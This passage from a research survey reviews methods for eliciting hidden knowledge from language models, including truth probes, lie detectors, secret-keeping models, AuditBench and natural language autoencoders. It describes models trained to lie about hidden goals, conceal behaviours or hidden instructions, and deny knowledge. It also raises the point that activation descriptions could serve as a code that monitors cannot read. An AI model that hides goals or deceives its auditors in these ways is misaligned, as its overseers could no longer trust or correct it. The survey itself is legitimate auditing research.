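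*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking features other than truth. Let h(q) be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) makes both terms zero, giving the lowest possible loss.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also tested which ones the method finds. They added "Banana" to half of a set of film review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was favourable fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned Alice's opinion. Those prompts stated that everyone copies Alice's answers,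 which made her opinion useful for predicting the next word. But predictors often have to represent what people believe as well as what is true, so the problem isn't just an artefact of odd prompts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most prominent difference may not be what the model knows.

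### From easy questions to hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a closer imitation of the vault problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for example, a model accepts the answer to an addition problem if its first digit is one too high. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each pairing of eight base models with 12 sets of questions.

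The main test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The easy questions represent cases that people can check, and Bob's hard ones represent cases where neither people nor the model's answers are reliable. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The best kind of probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions. The best kind therefore closed about 75% of the gap between the other two scores.

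Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when it used only Alice's easy questions, and 15% when it used all the questions, as its inventors intended. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give.

These results are encouraging, but the test is easier than the Alignment Research Center's problem in two ways. Someone who knew about the quirk could get the right answer without a probe, by changing "Bob" to "Alice" in the prompt. More importantly, Alice's correct labels contradict Bob's rule, so a probe that fits them can't have learned it. In the Center's problem, a human simulator, which answers as a person would, fits all the training labels. The nearest equivalent in this test is a probe that predicts the answer the character in the prompt would give, and the results from later layers suggest that some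 probes learned to do this.

### Truth, or something that goes with it?

More recent probes mostly learn from labelled examples of true and false statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model. They scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on but transferred well to only some of the other kinds. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. This shows that a general direction for truth exists, but not that it would work on a kind of truth left out of the training.

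A probe can also learn something that merely coincides with truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model must tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true answer is also the required answer, so a probe trained on those cases can't separate the two. In a new setting, such probes had an average AUROC of 0.376, worse than guessing, even though a linear map could still recover the true bit from the activations.

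von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for this kind of confusion in eight published probes. They built three tests in which the true answer is:

- the less likely continuation of the text;
- contrary to what the character the model is playing believes;
- in breach of an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

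Every probe failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including some where the right answer breaks an instruction, and it passed all three. This result is weaker evidence than it appears because they designed the new probe after seeing how the others had failed. The probe could still fail because of a fourth confusion that nobody has thought of.

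*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result. It compared two language models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so only its denials were lies. The visible text didn't help distinguish the lies from the honest denials, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The probe was trained on about 153,000 transcripts with labels that didn't depend on which model was speaking, so it can't just have learned to recognise these two models. However, it only scores a statement that someone puts to the model, so an investigator would have to suspect the goal before asking about it.

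### Models that keep secrets

In other tests, the investigator must come up with the answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever using it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. A larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two kinds of secret. One model follows an instruction hidden in its prompt in Base64, a code that looks like random letters. Another tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it.

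A smaller language model serves as the auditor. It receives the secret-keeper's response and the output of one method, then gets one guess if the secret is a word or gender and five if it is an instruction. It is told in advance which kind of secret to look for.

The researchers had the most success when they started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message. These methods, which don't use activations, revealed the gender and the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time. Methods that read the middle layers also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no trace of it. Almost no method worked when the model was asked directly about the Taboo word.

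The way researchers plant a secret can also distort the results. In an earlier draft, the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret so strongly that methods for reading the activations looked unrealistically good. Adding ten times as much ordinary conversation removed most of that advantage.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model without knowing its behaviour, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, partly because behaviours such as flattery show up in normal replies. Tools that tried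 many varied prompts raised this to as much as 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the most favourable group, but made almost no difference on models trained from example conversations. Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it.

### Decoders that answer in words

Probes produce a number, and sparse autoencoders produce features that people still have to interpret. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to answer questions about another model's activations. Its roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes/no classification tasks, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. None came from a model trained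 to keep a secret. The decoder still found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations, and scored 59% against 52% on the hidden instruction.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles' answers were often vague, and that pressing for detail led to confident but made-up answers. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the decoder reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. Such a decoder is close to a human simulator, because its answers match what a reader of the text would conclude.

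To discourage this, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on questions about what a model would go on to write, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. They also found a simple way to filter out made-up answers: ask the same question ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight responses agree. In their version of the secret-word test, 94.3% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 46.6% without the filter, but about four cases in five produced no accepted answer. For narrow tasks, extra training didn't make the decoders better than simple linear probes.

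Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses two copies of a language model. One describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so nobody needs to know what the activation means. In a test on a model with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, auditors had to find the single hidden motive behind them. They succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other tools for reading activations.

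The design resembles the 2022 prize proposal about reconstructing activations and has the same weakness, because the descriptions could work as a code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by having a language model choose between the true description of an activation and a rival. When the rival described a different activation, the model chose the true description in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the true description fluently rewritten to make one to four claims false, the model chose the true one only 56 to 64% of the time.

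Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for knowledge that nobody had planted. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read the decoder's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. This suggests that the activations contain information about writers that direct questions don't bring out.

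However, some of that information may come from the decoder. Its training began with descriptions that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote after reading the texts. The decoder could have learned from these how to recognise a teenage blogger, much as a flexible probe can learn its task by itself. A useful control would train a copy of Qwen3-8B on the same descriptions, with the text as input instead of the activations. The decoder is also less necessary when a stronger model is available, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the plain text than Qwen3-8B was.

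With more training, the decoders got better at rebuilding activations, but their descriptions became less informative about when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information helps too little with reconstruction, so other details displace it.

The table compares five of these studies and shows how much the investigators, or the people who set up the method, knew beforehand.

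| Study | Hidden content | Without reading activations | With activations | Known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Answers to yes/no questions | 67.2% | 71.2% | The questions |
| Mallen and colleagues | Right answers to Bob's hard questions | 0.53 (a probe for Bob's answers) | 0.79 | The questions, and answers to easy ones |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Whether a denial is a lie | 0.5 (the text can't help) | 0.995 | Which goal to ask about |
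| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 behaviours | 35.5% by chat, 58.0% with the best prompting tool | Under 52% | That there was a hidden behaviour |
| Anthropic | One motive | Under 3% (other tools for activations included) | 12–15% | That one motive explained the habits |

Reading activations has the clearest advantage when the text contains no clue and the investigator already knows what to ask. When the investigator must start from scratch, persistent prompting does at least as well in the broadest comparison. Anthropic's result is an exception, though most attempts in that work failed.

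### When nobody knows the answer

The experimenters in all of these tests know the answer, because otherwise they couldn't mark the results. Mallen and colleagues say this is why they avoided subjects in which experts actually struggle. The hidden content, such as a secret word, a goal or a writer's age, is therefore at most an unobserved fact.

Methods that recover such facts may not work for unfamiliar concepts. People can't label examples of a concept they don't have, or ask whether a model is lying about it. Starting a model's reply with "My secret is" works when the secret has a name, but otherwise the model will most likely continue with some familiar word.

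Decoders might do better, because a description that leaves out an important variable should make the activation harder to rebuild. But they learn to write from human text, so they may describe the variable with the nearest familiar phrase, or with odd wording that only the network rebuilding the activation can use. Efforts to make decoders more reliable could make this worse. To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward only statements it could check against the text. A correct description of an unfamiliar concept would probably get no reward, and an auditor might also mistake it for an invention.

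A closer test would hide a variable from the people who label the data. One team could write a simulator of the vault in which a rule determines when the camera can be trusted. A program would pick the rule at random from a very large set, and the rule might combine the timing of several small changes in the picture. People who don't know the rule would watch the recordings and label whether the diamond is there, so some labels would be wrong. A network would then learn to predict the recordings. The first team, who can look up the rule, would use a probe and interventions to confirm that the network had learned it.

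A second team would receive the network, the recordings and the human labels, but not the rule. It would try to compute the hidden variable from the network's activations and write a lesson explaining it. Some of the networks should come from simulators with no hidden rule, so that a team that always claimed to find one would lose points. A third team would attempt the same task with only the recordings and labels, to check whether the second team could have succeeded without the network.

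Suppose that on new recordings the third team identifies the variable with an AUROC of 0.60, the second with 0.75, and the first team's probe with 0.90. Access to the network would have given the second team half of the possible improvement over the third, (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60). To test the lesson, new volunteers could study it and try to spot the variable themselves, while a control group practised on the same recordings without the lesson. A team might achieve much of the possible improvement but produce a lesson that helps volunteers little, which would mean the team had located the concept without being able to explain it.

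The second team could use the same set-up to test for a human simulator, by training a reporter on the human labels and asking it about the diamond in the recordings where those labels are wrong. Jerpelea's planted text variable, which a small transformer partly learned, would be an easy place to start. A variable that a short program can generate is probably much simpler than the concepts a large network might learn from nature, so success would be limited evidence. Failure would be more informative if the second team had enough time, because methods that can't find a simple unnamed variable are unlikely to find a complicated one.
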